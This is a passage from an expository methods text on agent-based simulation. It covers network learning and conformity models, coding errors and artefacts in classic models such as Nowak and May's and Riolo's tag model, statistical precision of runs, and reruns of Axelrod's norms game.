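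However, having few neighbours does not guarantee fast convergence. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, proved that the shape of the network matters more than the number of links. Convergence is fast if the network resembles a line or a grid, where a cluster has few links to the outside. If each agent has a fixed number of randomly chosen neighbours, the wait can grow exponentially with the population. Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, showed for a related model that even a fully mixed population does not always have to wait so long. Anyone who relies on a long-run theorem should therefore calculate or simulate the waiting time for the network, noise level and population in question.

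Long-run theorems about learning can also be weaker than they seem. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) studied agents who repeatedly choose an action and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. They proved that in a connected society, where a chain of neighbours links any two agents, everyone's expected payoff is the same in the long run. An agent who can see a neighbour's results eventually does at least as well as that neighbour and so, through the chain, at least as well as everyone else.

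The common payoff need not be the best one. In a finite society, everyone can abandon the better action after an unlucky start and switch to one whose success rate they already know. They then produce no new evidence about the better action, so they never return to it. In one of Bala and Goyal's examples, even an infinite society can fail this way. Everyone initially mildly favours the better action and sees the results of two immediate neighbours and of the same five people, the "Royal Family". If all five fail on their first try, the whole society switches permanently. With a success probability of 0.6, the chance of five failures is about 1%. Without the Royal Family, the infinite society is certain to learn which action is better.

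Bala and Goyal used simulation to see how this applies to finite societies. They found that when agents were in a circle with no Royal Family, the probability of settling on the worse action fell roughly exponentially as the number of agents grew. This suggested that the upper bound in their theorem was close to the true value.

### Two models of conformity

A theorem and a simulation on the same subject can also seem to contradict each other. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, proved that a community on any network will come to believe and declare the truth in the long run, even if its members like to agree with their neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, simulated communities whose members also like to conform, and some split permanently into two camps.

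In Mohseni and Williams's model, the agents want to know which of two states of the world is true. At each turn, one agent receives private evidence and makes a public declaration, weighing the probability that the declaration is true against the share of neighbours who have declared the same thing. The other agents then infer what evidence might have led to it. If an agent contradicts all its neighbours, the others infer that the evidence was probably strong.

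Weatherall and O'Connor add conformity to a network model of scientists that grew out of Bala and Goyal's. Their agents choose between action A, which succeeds half the time, and a slightly better action B. The agents see their neighbours' results and update their beliefs correctly, but do not try to work out what their neighbours know. Each agent adds $k$ to its estimate of an action's success rate for every neighbour who took that action in the last round, and subtracts $k$ for every neighbour who took the other.

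The models differ in several assumptions:

| | Mohseni and Williams | Weatherall and O'Connor |
|---|---|---|
| What agents learn from others | Declarations, which everyone hears | Results, which only neighbours see |
| How they interpret it | They allow for the speaker's wish to conform | They take the results at face value |
| Where new evidence comes from | Nature supplies it, whatever the agent declares | It concerns only the action the agent takes |
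| Wish to conform | Varies, and some agents may care only about truth | The same for everyone |

An especially important difference between the models is where the agents get their evidence. If Weatherall and O'Connor's agents all take action A to conform, they produce no evidence about B, whereas Mohseni and Williams's agents keep receiving evidence even when they all declare the same thing. Mohseni and Williams also assume that this evidence can be arbitrarily strong, so a sufficiently truth-seeking agent can always be persuaded to speak out.

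According to Weatherall and O'Connor, an earlier version of Mohseni and Williams's model also assumed that after each declaration the speaker "dies" and a random new agent takes over. Replacement can affect whether the community declares the truth. An agent who gives conformity more than half the weight will never contradict a unanimous neighbourhood, however strong the evidence. If all the agents were like this and began by declaring the falsehood, then without replacement they would declare it forever.

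Weatherall and O'Connor used simulation because they thought an analytical solution would be intractable, but a special case is easy to solve. Suppose there are two groups of six, with every member linked to the rest of their group and a single link between the groups. Everyone in one group takes A, and everyone in the other takes B. The A group's linking agent has five neighbours who take A and one who takes B, so conformity gives A an advantage of $8k$. Estimated success rates lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by less than 1. If $k$ is at least 1/8, this agent will never switch. Neither will anyone else, because the other linking agent is in the mirror-image position and the remaining agents face more pressure to conform. The split is permanent, although the A group's linking agent will eventually learn that B is better.

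Weatherall and O'Connor used simulations to measure how often such splits arise from random starting beliefs, running 1,024 simulations of 10,000 rounds for most combinations of parameter values. In networks made of two tightly knit groups, 25% to 50% of runs ended in polarization when $k$ was large enough. They also tried a version in which agents occasionally ignored conformity and acted on their beliefs alone. Groups still polarized when such experimentation was rare. But these agents keep producing evidence about B, so a split that lasts 10,000 rounds may eventually disappear in a longer run.

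Mohseni and Williams also used simulation to study shorter periods, running each combination of settings 10,000 times for 100 turns. With 20 agents, each gets an average of only five turns. Networks in which all links run through one central agent did worst, and circles did best. Weatherall and O'Connor found a similar pattern. With $k = 0.1$ and success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55, all the agents ended up taking the better action in 87% of runs on a circle, but in only 57% on a circle with an added central agent linked to everyone. The two models thus give similar short-run results for these networks, although their long-run results differ.

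### AI and the decision to attempt a proof

AI systems proved several long-open conjectures in 2026, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified some of the proofs. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the proof of one of them, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* The closest example for learning agents is GPT-6.0 Astra's contribution to the analysis of fictitious play. It is therefore worth giving an AI system a precise statement of a claim before deciding that the claim is too hard to prove, and returning to models of agents that seemed intractable a few years ago. If Lean accepts the proof, the researcher still has to check that the formal statement describes the same agents as the simulation.

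## Finding errors in the program

A program that passes its tests on solved cases can still go wrong on unsolved ones. When it produces a surprising result there, the researcher has to find out whether the result comes from the assumptions of interest. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two other possible sources. An error is a difference between the model the developer believes the program contains and the one it actually contains, such as a loop that should go through all the agents but skips some. Verification is the search for errors. An artefact is a result that depends on an incidental choice the developer wrongly believed to be harmless, and it can occur even when the program does exactly what the developer intended. For example, a modeller might put agents on a grid of squares only because they have to be placed somewhere.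 If the result disappears on a grid of hexagons, it was an artefact.

Whether code contains an error depends on what the programmer meant it to do. Galán and colleagues point out that a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 is correct if the programmer intended it to. Verifying a program therefore means comparing its code with a description of the model. Axelrod, whom they quote, found that this often took much more work than writing the program.

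### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and plays against its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, a defector earns a larger amount, called the temptation, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Every player then simultaneously copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

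If everyone played everyone, defectors would take over. On the grid, cooperators and defectors coexisted. With a temptation payoff of 1.85, the share of cooperators settled at about 32% from most starting positions. Others took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran Nowak and May's model with players updating one at a time. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. Simultaneous updating produced the same symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found, but when players updated one at a time, all of them were defecting within about 100 generations. Huberman and Glance argued that people and animals rarely act in unison, so a simulation of them should not update every player at once.

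The payoffs may explain why timing matters at a temptation of 1.85. Along a straight border, a defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.55, while the cooperators facing it earn 6. At the corner of a block, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.25, more than any cooperator can. Cooperators therefore do well along straight borders and badly near corners. Simultaneous copying keeps a straight border straight as it moves, while copying one at a time makes it ragged and creates new corners. At 1.3, a corner defector earns only 6.5, so a ragged border does less damage.

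Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, replied to the criticism. They defended the benefit of spatial structure as general and robust across a variety of settings. Later reruns partly support each side. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, tried four changes to the model on an 81-by-81 grid:

- Players update one at a time.
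- Players do not play against themselves.
- Two defectors earn 0.1 from each other instead of nothing.
- Players occasionally choose at random.

At a temptation of 1.85, any one of the four changes was enough to destroy cooperation. With 5% random choices, for example, only about 3% of players cooperated, most of them by chance. At a temptation of 1.3, more than half the players still cooperated in the long run, even with all four changes made together.

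Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested far more cases, with 1,681 games, several copying rules and 100 runs for each combination. They found that the order of updating seldom mattered. Under Nowak and May's copying rule, it made an important difference only in a small set of games, which included the one Huberman and Glance chose. But the copying rule mattered a great deal. When players chose whom to copy partly at random, instead of always copying the best, the grid's benefit to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. The result at 1.85 is thus an artefact of simultaneous updating, and the wider claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on a copying rule that Huberman and Glance did not vary.

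### Cooperation between similar agents

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod (2001) concluded that agents can come to cooperate, without returning favours or expecting any return, by donating to others with "sufficiently similar" inherited tags. Their model has 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. The recipient gains 1 and the donor loses 0.1. The program then compares each agent with a randomly chosen rival, and the one with the higher score gets an offspring. Some offspring receive a new random tag or a slightly altered tolerance. With three meetings per generation, agents donated 73.6% of the time.

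In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) each wrote a new program from the published description, each in a different kind of programming language. The two programs' results matched each other, and they matched the original's when there were three or more meetings per generation. With two meetings, agents donated 42.6% of the time in the new programs and 4.3% in the original.

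The description did not settle what happens when the two agents have equal scores. Edmonds and Hales had broken such ties at random. When they let the agent under review win every tie, they reproduced the published figures almost exactly. They then tested other details of the model:

| Version of the program | Donations with two meetings | Donations with three meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | 4.3% | 73.6% |
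| Rebuilt, ties broken at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Rebuilt, agent under review wins ties | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Rebuilt, rival wins ties | 49.6% | 73.7% |
| Ties at random, tolerance fixed at zero | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| Agent under review wins ties, tolerance fixed at zero | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ties at random, tags copied with slight noise | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Donation only if the difference is strictly less than tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% |

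These tests undermine the original explanation. When ties are broken at random, agents who tolerate no difference donate more often than before, so cooperation does not need tolerance of similar tags. It comes from agents with identical tags, which are almost always copies of the same ancestor. Edmonds and Hales found that almost none of the donations went to agents with different tags, and that slightly imperfect copying destroys cooperation.

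Fixing tolerance at zero does end donation if the agent under review wins ties, but for a different reason. At the start no two agents share a tag, so nobody donates and all scores are equal. Every agent then leaves exactly one offspring, and groups with identical tags never form.

The last row concerns another kind of tie, between the tag difference and the tolerance. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance must donate to its exact copies, because a difference of zero is no greater than a tolerance of zero. If the difference must be strictly smaller than the tolerance, the agent can refuse everyone, and agents who never donate take over. Edmonds and Hales therefore narrowed the conclusion to compulsory donation between agents with identical tags, in groups that can copy themselves exactly.

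The 73.6% was an artefact, as Galán and colleagues define the term, of a choice between "less than" and "no greater than", together with perfect copying. The original program may have contained no error, since its treatment of equal scores was consistent with the description.

### Scientists exploring a landscape

One model can have both kinds of problem. In 2009, the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists moving over a landscape where each place is a research approach and its height is the significance of what the approach would reveal. "Followers" favour approaches that others have already tried, "mavericks" avoid them, and a third group ignores other people's work. Followers on their own did worse than the third group, and mavericks did far better than both. Mavericks also made followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mix of the two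 for many fields.

J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson reexamined the model in 2015 and found errors behind these conclusions. They argued that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the work. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman cite the exchange in their discussion of coding errors.

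In the same year, Johanna Thoma objected to the model's assumptions. She read it as implying that everyone should be a maverick, which she attributed to implausible modelling choices. In her own version, a mixture of explorers and followers did help if scientists were flexible enough and knew enough about one another's research. Correcting the code could not have produced this result, because her objection applies even to a program that follows Weisberg and Muldoon's description perfectly.

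### Rounding

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Galán and colleagues give the example of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2, which comes out slightly below zero in the standard format. Suppose an agent has savings of 0.6, pays 0.4 for rent and 0.2 for food, and leaves the simulation if its savings fall below zero. The agent should have exactly zero left and stay, but the program computes a negative balance and removes it.

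Gary Polhill, Luis Izquierdo and Nicholas Gotts showed in 2005 that rounding can change how simulated agents behave. They also explained that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, may differ in the arithmetic they use. The same code can therefore give different results on two computers. These effects are errors if the researcher meant the agents to follow ordinary arithmetic, as nearly every published description implies.

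Rounding can also break ties like those in Riolo and colleagues' model. Suppose two agents each receive one donation and make three, so that both should score 0.7. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an agent who receives first and then gives scores about 0.7000000000000001, while one who makes all three donations first scores 0.7. A program that compares these scores will always rank the first agent higher and will not apply the researcher's rule for ties.

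### Six checks

These cases suggest an order for checking a program, starting with the cheapest tests.

The researcher should first compare the program's results with solved cases, testing parts of the model separately if the whole has no solution. The reproduction step in Riolo and colleagues' model is easy to solve when all 100 agents have equal scores. If the program breaks ties at random, an agent loses its own comparison with probability 1/2, and the probability that it replaces none of the other 99 agents is $(1-\tfrac{1}{198})^{99} \approx 0.61$. About 30 agents should therefore leave no offspring. If the agent under review always wins ties, every agent leaves exactly one offspring, and if the rival always wins, about 37 agents leave none. Running a single generation would have shown how the original program treated ties. Norman Ehrentreich similarly analysed one step of a well-known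 artificial stock market as a Markov chain. He found that its random mutations, which should have been neutral, pushed the agents' rate of learning upwards.

Extreme values come next, because they often make the right answer obvious. If option B always succeeds, the two-option learner should never leave it after trying it once. Extreme values can also test an explanation, but a single test may mislead. If tolerance of similar tags produced the donations in Riolo and colleagues' model, setting tolerance to zero should end them. It does in the version that matches their published figures, so this test alone would have seemed to confirm their explanation. The mistake appears only when the researcher also changes how the model treats ties, which is a reason to repeat the extreme cases after the next check.

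The third check is to vary the order of updating and the treatment of ties. *Timing matters* (2010) advises modellers to use simultaneous updating only if they have good reason to think that the real system has an external clock, and even then to test how much it affects the results. Intermediate cases are worth trying too. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes experiments by Carlos Grilo and Luís Correia in which small changes in the degree of synchrony sometimes had an abrupt effect on cooperation. For ties, the researcher can change each "greater than" in the code to "greater than or equal to", and vice versa, then run the program again. This check would have revealed the artefact at a temptation of 1.85 and both of the ties that Edmonds and Hales found.

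Researchers can check the arithmetic by using whole numbers wherever possible. In Riolo and colleagues' model, counting in tenths makes a donation worth 10 and its cost 1, so equal scores stay equal. Running the program on another computer or with another compiler may reveal problems that remain. A check can also show that a strange result is not an error. In a version of Nowak and May's game without self-play, Roca and colleagues found that the share of cooperators at a temptation of exactly 1.4 was out of line with the shares at 1.3999 and 1.4001. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm note that this difference persists with whole-number payoffs, so rounding does not explain it. Multiplying all the payoffs by five gives 5 and 7 instead of 1 and 1.4. A defector with five cooperating neighbours then earns 35, the same as a cooperator with seven, and this tie exists only at 1.4.

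After these checks, a second team should rebuild the model from its description without seeing the code, since people who have read the code may copy its mistakes. If a single rebuild disagrees with the original, either program could be wrong. Edmonds and Hales had two rebuilds that agreed with each other but not with the original, which suggested that the fault lay in the original program or its description. They also compared results across many settings. At three meetings per generation the results agreed almost perfectly, so they would have missed the problem if they had tested only that setting. A rebuild that broadly matches the original may still expose gaps in the description. Radax and Rengs rebuilt a Prisoner's Dilemma model by Epstein and matched its general behaviour but only some of its numbers, which suggested that the original contained unstated assumptions.

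Last, the researcher should publish the code, including the version and settings behind each figure. With published code, anyone could have looked up how Riolo and colleagues' program treated equal scores. Published code also helps when authors need to correct their work, as Weatherall and O'Connor did in 2023 for two figures in their conformity paper. Without it, later researchers may be unable to repeat a study. The code for the first of Axelrod's computer tournaments is lost, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025).

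### Coding errors and errors in prose

Some philosophers think the risk of coding errors is a reason to avoid simulation. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply that this risk would count against simulation only if coding errors were more common than mistakes in verbal arguments, such as using a word in two senses. They see no reason to think so. Even if coding errors were more common, they argue, simulation would not be at a disadvantage, because other people can find and fix the errors once the code is available. Researchers sometimes find serious errors even without the code, by rebuilding the model.

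The case of Riolo and colleagues supports this argument. Their most important mistake was a sentence that credited similar tags with an effect that came from identical ones. Edmonds and Hales could show this within two years because the model was precise enough to rebuild and alter. If Riolo and colleagues had only asked readers to imagine a society of tagged agents, it is hard to see how anyone could have settled the matter.

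The other cases are less favourable. Huberman and Glance challenged Nowak and May's result after only a year, but the artefact came from a rule stated openly in the paper, and researchers were still working out its extent 15 years later. Alexander and colleagues published their criticism of Weisberg and Muldoon six years after the original paper. Rounding errors are hard to spot even in published code, since an instruction to remove agents with savings below zero looks correct. Readers of Riolo and colleagues' paper could not tell how the program treated ties, whereas a reader can find a fallacy in a verbal argument from the text alone.

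Mayo-Wilson and Zollman are right that code makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check it. Wilensky and Rand (2007) observed in *Making Models Match* that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models had never been replicated by anyone except their original developer. The coding errors that have been found can't show whether such errors are more common than errors in prose, since they are known only because somebody checked.

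## How many runs, and how long

Even a correct program gives only an estimate of how often something happens, because other seeds would have given a different count. If an outcome has probability $p$ and the researcher makes $n$ independent runs, the share of runs in which it occurs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The usual measure of Monte Carlo error for a frequency is the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true probability of the outcome and $n$ is the number of independent runs. The observed share usually lies within two standard errors of $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the standard error is 0.05 for 100 runs and 0.005 for 10,000, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. Since $p$ is unknown, the researcher estimates the standard error by using the observed share instead.

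Some studies still rely on a single run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations of language-model agents for this, and simulates an online forum in 30 runs with different seeds. Thirty runs may be plenty to estimate an average that varies little from run to run, but they leave a standard error of about nine percentage points when estimating a frequency near one half.

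### Outcomes that never appear

The formula fails when an outcome never occurs, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The researcher can instead ask how large $p$ could be without making the result surprising. The chance that $n$ runs all miss the outcome is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. With 95% confidence, the outcome's probability is below about $3/n$.

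| Runs | Standard error at $p=0.5$ | Standard error at $p=0.9$ | Upper bound if the outcome never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 9.5 points | 26% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.03% |

(For ten runs the approximation is poor, and the table gives the exact figure.)

In the polarization study, none of the first 1,000 coherence-minded groups with outside reasons reached agreement, which is compatible with a probability of agreement as high as 0.3%. The later million runs put the probability below 0.01%, and 1,000 runs will miss an outcome that rare at least nine times in ten.

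### Comparing two rules

Suppose one decision rule succeeds in 90% of runs and another in 92%. With $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1 + 0.92\times0.08}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1636}{n}}.$$

A test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. The test's power is the probability that it will do so when the difference is real. For a power of 80%, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, because the estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value one time in five. Therefore

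$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\times0.1636}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

runs of each rule. With 100 runs of each, the power would be about 8%, hardly better than the 5% rate of false alarms. A gap of one point would need roughly four times as many runs as a gap of two.

Researchers who can add runs at will can make almost any difference statistically significant. The two-option learner, for example, has a small lead over an agent who picks at random. With 10,000 steps for each agent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points and the lead is not significant. A million steps for each reduce the standard error to 0.07 points, which makes the lead significant by a wide margin. The learner has not improved, and a short proof had already shown that the difference is not zero. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret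 simulation model results*, advise against such tests altogether. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, argues that the size of an effect matters much more than its existence. The size of the learner's lead depends on the options' success probabilities. It is about half a point when they are 0.5 and 0.6, but 32 points when they are 0.1 and 0.9.

Adding runs until a difference becomes significant is worse. If two rules are equally good and the researcher tests after every 100 runs, stopping at the first significant result or after ten tests, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. The researcher can avoid this by using a pilot study to measure how much the results vary, then fixing the number of runs beforehand. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study of medical prediction methods,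 set its numbers of runs this way and did not change them once the main results were in.

### Matching the luck

Comparisons become sharper if both rules face the same random events. For two results $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{var}(X)+\operatorname{var}(Y)-2\operatorname{cov}(X,Y),$$

so the difference varies less when good luck for one rule is also good luck for the other. The obvious method is to give both programs the same seed, but this often fails. The two-option learner uses one draw per step, to decide whether it succeeds. The random agent needs two, because it also draws to choose its option. The second draw therefore decides the learner's second result but the random agent's first, and the two stay out of line from then on.

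*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in models of disease. If a vaccine prevents one person's infection, the program no longer draws that person's incubation time, and the next person gets a different random number. Each simulation is still valid on its own, but the pairs no longer match. The paper's remedy is to calculate every draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "success at step 7".

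With draws matched in this way, the learner and the random agent get different results only when they choose different options and the draw falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens on 5% of steps. The variance of the difference falls from about 0.49 per step to 0.05, so a tenth as many steps give the same precision.

The reduction in runs shrinks as the change being tested alters more of the simulation. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, simulated a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. Compared with ordinary reuse of a seed, full matching cut the number of runs needed 38-fold when the programme reached 10% of women, but only threefold when it reached 90%. In their model of HIV prevention, the reduction for infections averted was 24-fold after five years and 1.4-fold after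 fifty, by which time the programme had affected most of the population. Matching helps most with small effects over short periods, which are the hardest to detect without it.

### Steps within a run

A run of 10,000 steps does not usually provide 10,000 independent observations, because each step starts where the last one ended. This hardly matters for the two-option learner, because it switches so often. A version that switches after only one failure in fifty leaves A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.008, so its long-run share for B is still five ninths. But it stays on each option for 100 steps or more on average, so 10,000 steps give only about as much precision as 91 independent observations. Treating the steps as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, when the true figure is 5.2.

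The starting state also biases the average. If the stubborn learner starts with A, it spends on average only 30% of its first 100 steps on B. More runs of 100 steps would estimate that 30% more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the long-run share. By step 400 the effect of the start has almost vanished. The researcher can therefore use replication and deletion, which discards the first 400 steps of each run, averages the rest and treats that average as one observation. Another method, batch means, cuts one long run into blocks long enough for their averages to be nearly independent. It discards the start-up phase only once, but it depends on that run visiting all the states that matter.

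For most models nobody can calculate how long the start-up phase lasts. Researchers commonly plot the average of many runs and judge by eye when the curve has levelled off. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) replaces this judgement with an automatic procedure. The procedure divides a run into 128 blocks, ignores the first four, and tests whether the averages of the remaining blocks look like draws from a normal distribution with little correlation between neighbouring blocks. If they do not, it doubles the length of the run and tests again. Once the start-up phase is over, it adds runs, or lengthens the single run, until the confidence interval is as narrow as the researcher requested. Because the width of the interval determines when it stops, regardless of which rule is ahead, it avoids the worst danger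 of adding runs along the way.

Vandin and colleagues applied their automatic procedure to a market in which three traders repeatedly bet on an event, believing its probability to be 30%, 50% and 80%. In 2014, Kets and colleagues had simulated this market 1,000 times for 100,000 steps, discarded the first 90,000 steps, and concluded that all three traders could keep some wealth in the long run. When the true probability was 60%, their settings gave the traders 9%, 52% and 39% of the wealth. The automatic procedure found that the start-up phase lasted more than 4,000,000 steps, after which the shares were 0%, 67% and 33%. Bottazzi and Giachini had already proved that at most two of the traders can survive. The 1,000 runs had made the earlier estimates very precise, but a third trader appeared to survive because the runs stopped too early.

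Kets and colleagues also concluded that the average price matched the event's true probability. They used the range containing the middle 90% of their 1,000 run averages as a confidence interval, but that range shows how much individual runs differ and does not shrink with more runs. An interval for the overall average is about 32 times narrower (the square root of 1,000) and shows a small but real difference between the average price and the probability.

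The second model was a large simulated economy that its developers had run 100 times. Vandin and colleagues found that some periods needed as many as 378 runs to reach the precision they had chosen. When they made agents 50% more averse to risk, 100 runs gave little power to detect changes in bankruptcies at the height of the crisis, while the number of runs chosen automatically kept the power above 80%. But they tested each of 400 periods separately, which at the 5% level would produce 20 false alarms on average if nothing had changed. The procedure does not yet correct for this.

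Some models have no single long-run average. In a market with two traders, the price may end up near one trader's belief or the other's, depending on chance events early in the run. Vandin and colleagues detect this by comparing the average from one long run with the average from many separate runs. In one such market, the long run gave an average price of 0.498 and the separate runs gave 0.426, because some had settled near 0.2 and others near 0.5. This check can still fail if every run ends while it is near the same temporary state.

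### Runs that reach the cut-off

When a study measures how long something takes, runs that reach the horizon without finishing bias the average downwards. In the polarization study, 32 runs did not finish, so the true average for agents with unlimited memory is higher than the reported 61,291 steps, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge.

The bias is probably small. By the earlier bound of 1 in 25,000 per step, a run with one reason left to share needs at most 25,000 more steps on average. If all 32 unfinished runs were in that position, completing them would raise the overall average by at most about 2,000 steps. The limit falls to about 800 if the published figure already includes them at the cut-off of 100,000 steps each. Where no such argument is available, the researcher can report the median and the number of unfinished runs. Once more than half the runs have finished, completing the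 rest does not change the median.

### Axelrod's norms game

In other models, a longer run can reverse the conclusion. The best-known case is Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), which studied when a group without a central authority will enforce a rule against harmful behaviour.

The model has 20 agents. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, both between 0 and 1 in steps of one seventh. An agent gets four opportunities per generation to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. For each opportunity, the chance that any given agent would see the defection is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent with the opportunity knows this chance and defects if it is lower than its boldness. A defector gains 3 points and everyone else loses 1. Anyone who sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to their vengefulness, in which case the defector loses 9 points and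 the punisher loses 2.

At the end of a generation, agents who score at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below have none, and the rest have one. The program keeps the population at 20. It stores boldness and vengefulness as three binary digits each, and each digit has a 1% chance of changing when an agent reproduces.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, two with little of either, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. He saw a common pattern in how the populations changed from one generation to the next. Boldness falls first, because vengeful agents punish defection. Vengefulness then falls, because agents lose points by punishing others and get no direct return. Boldness then rises again,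 because nobody punishes it. He concluded that the norm eventually collapses.

He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. The payoffs are unchanged, and an agent is as likely to punish a lenient observer as a defector. This time the norm was firmly in place after 100 generations in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the population starts with enough vengefulness.

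Five successes in five runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation used for outcomes that never appear. The length of the runs turned out to be a bigger problem than their number.

### The rerun

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for a million generations. They ran each game for two million times as many generations as Axelrod's five runs had in total, and note that such computing power did not exist in 1986. Without metanorms, the norm collapsed almost every time, as Axelrod had concluded. With metanorms, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

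They also showed that the starting population cannot matter in the long run. The model is a Markov chain with $64^{20}$ states, about $10^{36}$, and mutation can turn any state into any other in a single generation. The share of time the model spends in each state therefore approaches the same value from every start. *Axelrod's metanorms models* adds that this would fail without mutation, because a population of identical agents would then never change. Axelrod observed that the outcome depended on initial vengefulness, which was a sign that 100 generations fell within the start-up phase. If a model's starting state cannot affect its long-run behavior, researchers can test whether their runs are long enough by starting some from each extreme. As long as the results differ, the runs are too short to support a claim about the long run.

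The metanorm fails because it at first suppresses defection so well that selection stops maintaining vengefulness. When everyone is vengeful, an observer who doesn't punish a defector risks losing 9 points to each of 18 others. If each has a chance $S$ of noticing, the expected loss is $162S$, whereas punishing loses the observer 2 points. Punishing is therefore better only if $S$ is above about 1 in 81, and cautious agents defect only when $S$ is low. When boldness reaches zero, nobody defects and vengefulness has no effect on scores. Vengefulness then drifts up or down through chance differences in how many offspring agents leave. If it drifts low enough, a bold mutant can defect unpunished and its descendants take over.

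Galán and Izquierdo found that other changes affected the result as well:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result over 200,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Penalty and cost of metapunishment divided by ten | The norm collapses quickly |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm survives in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | The norm collapses in nearly all runs |

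They consider the smaller metapunishments more realistic. In the original game, an agent could lose up to 3,078 points in a round for failing to punish others, while defecting earned it 3. The larger reward for defecting helps the norm because it leads to more defections, so agents who fail to punish them are more likely to be caught.

When asked whether a million generations is relevant to human societies, Galán and Izquierdo reply that nothing in the model ties a generation to a length of real time, so nobody can say whether 100 generations is short or long. They also distinguish delaying a norm's collapse from preventing it, and only long runs provide evidence about prevention. Axelrod's claim would have been correct if limited to 100 generations.

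### A second rerun

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, repeated the long runs and got a different figure:

| Study | Length of runs | Without metanorms | With metanorms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | 100 generations | Three different outcomes in 5 runs | Norm in place in all 5 runs |
| Galán and Izquierdo | 1,000,000 generations | Collapse in almost all of 1,000 runs | Collapse in nearly 70% of 1,000 runs |
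| Mahmoud and colleagues | 1,000,000 generations | Collapse in all 10 runs | Collapse in 13% of 1,000 runs |

The standard errors of the two metanorms figures are below 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 60 points. Mahmoud and colleagues traced the gap to how the models handle equal scores. When nobody defects, all scores and their standard deviation are zero. Every agent is then both average, which entitles it to one offspring, and one standard deviation above average, which entitles it to two. Galán and Izquierdo gave every agent two offspring and removed half of the offspring at random, which lets vengefulness drift quickly. In one example, average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. Mahmoud and colleagues gave every agent one offspring, so vengefulness changed only by mutation while nobody defected. Galán and Izquierdo had warned in a note that how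 this case is handled could alter the long-term results.

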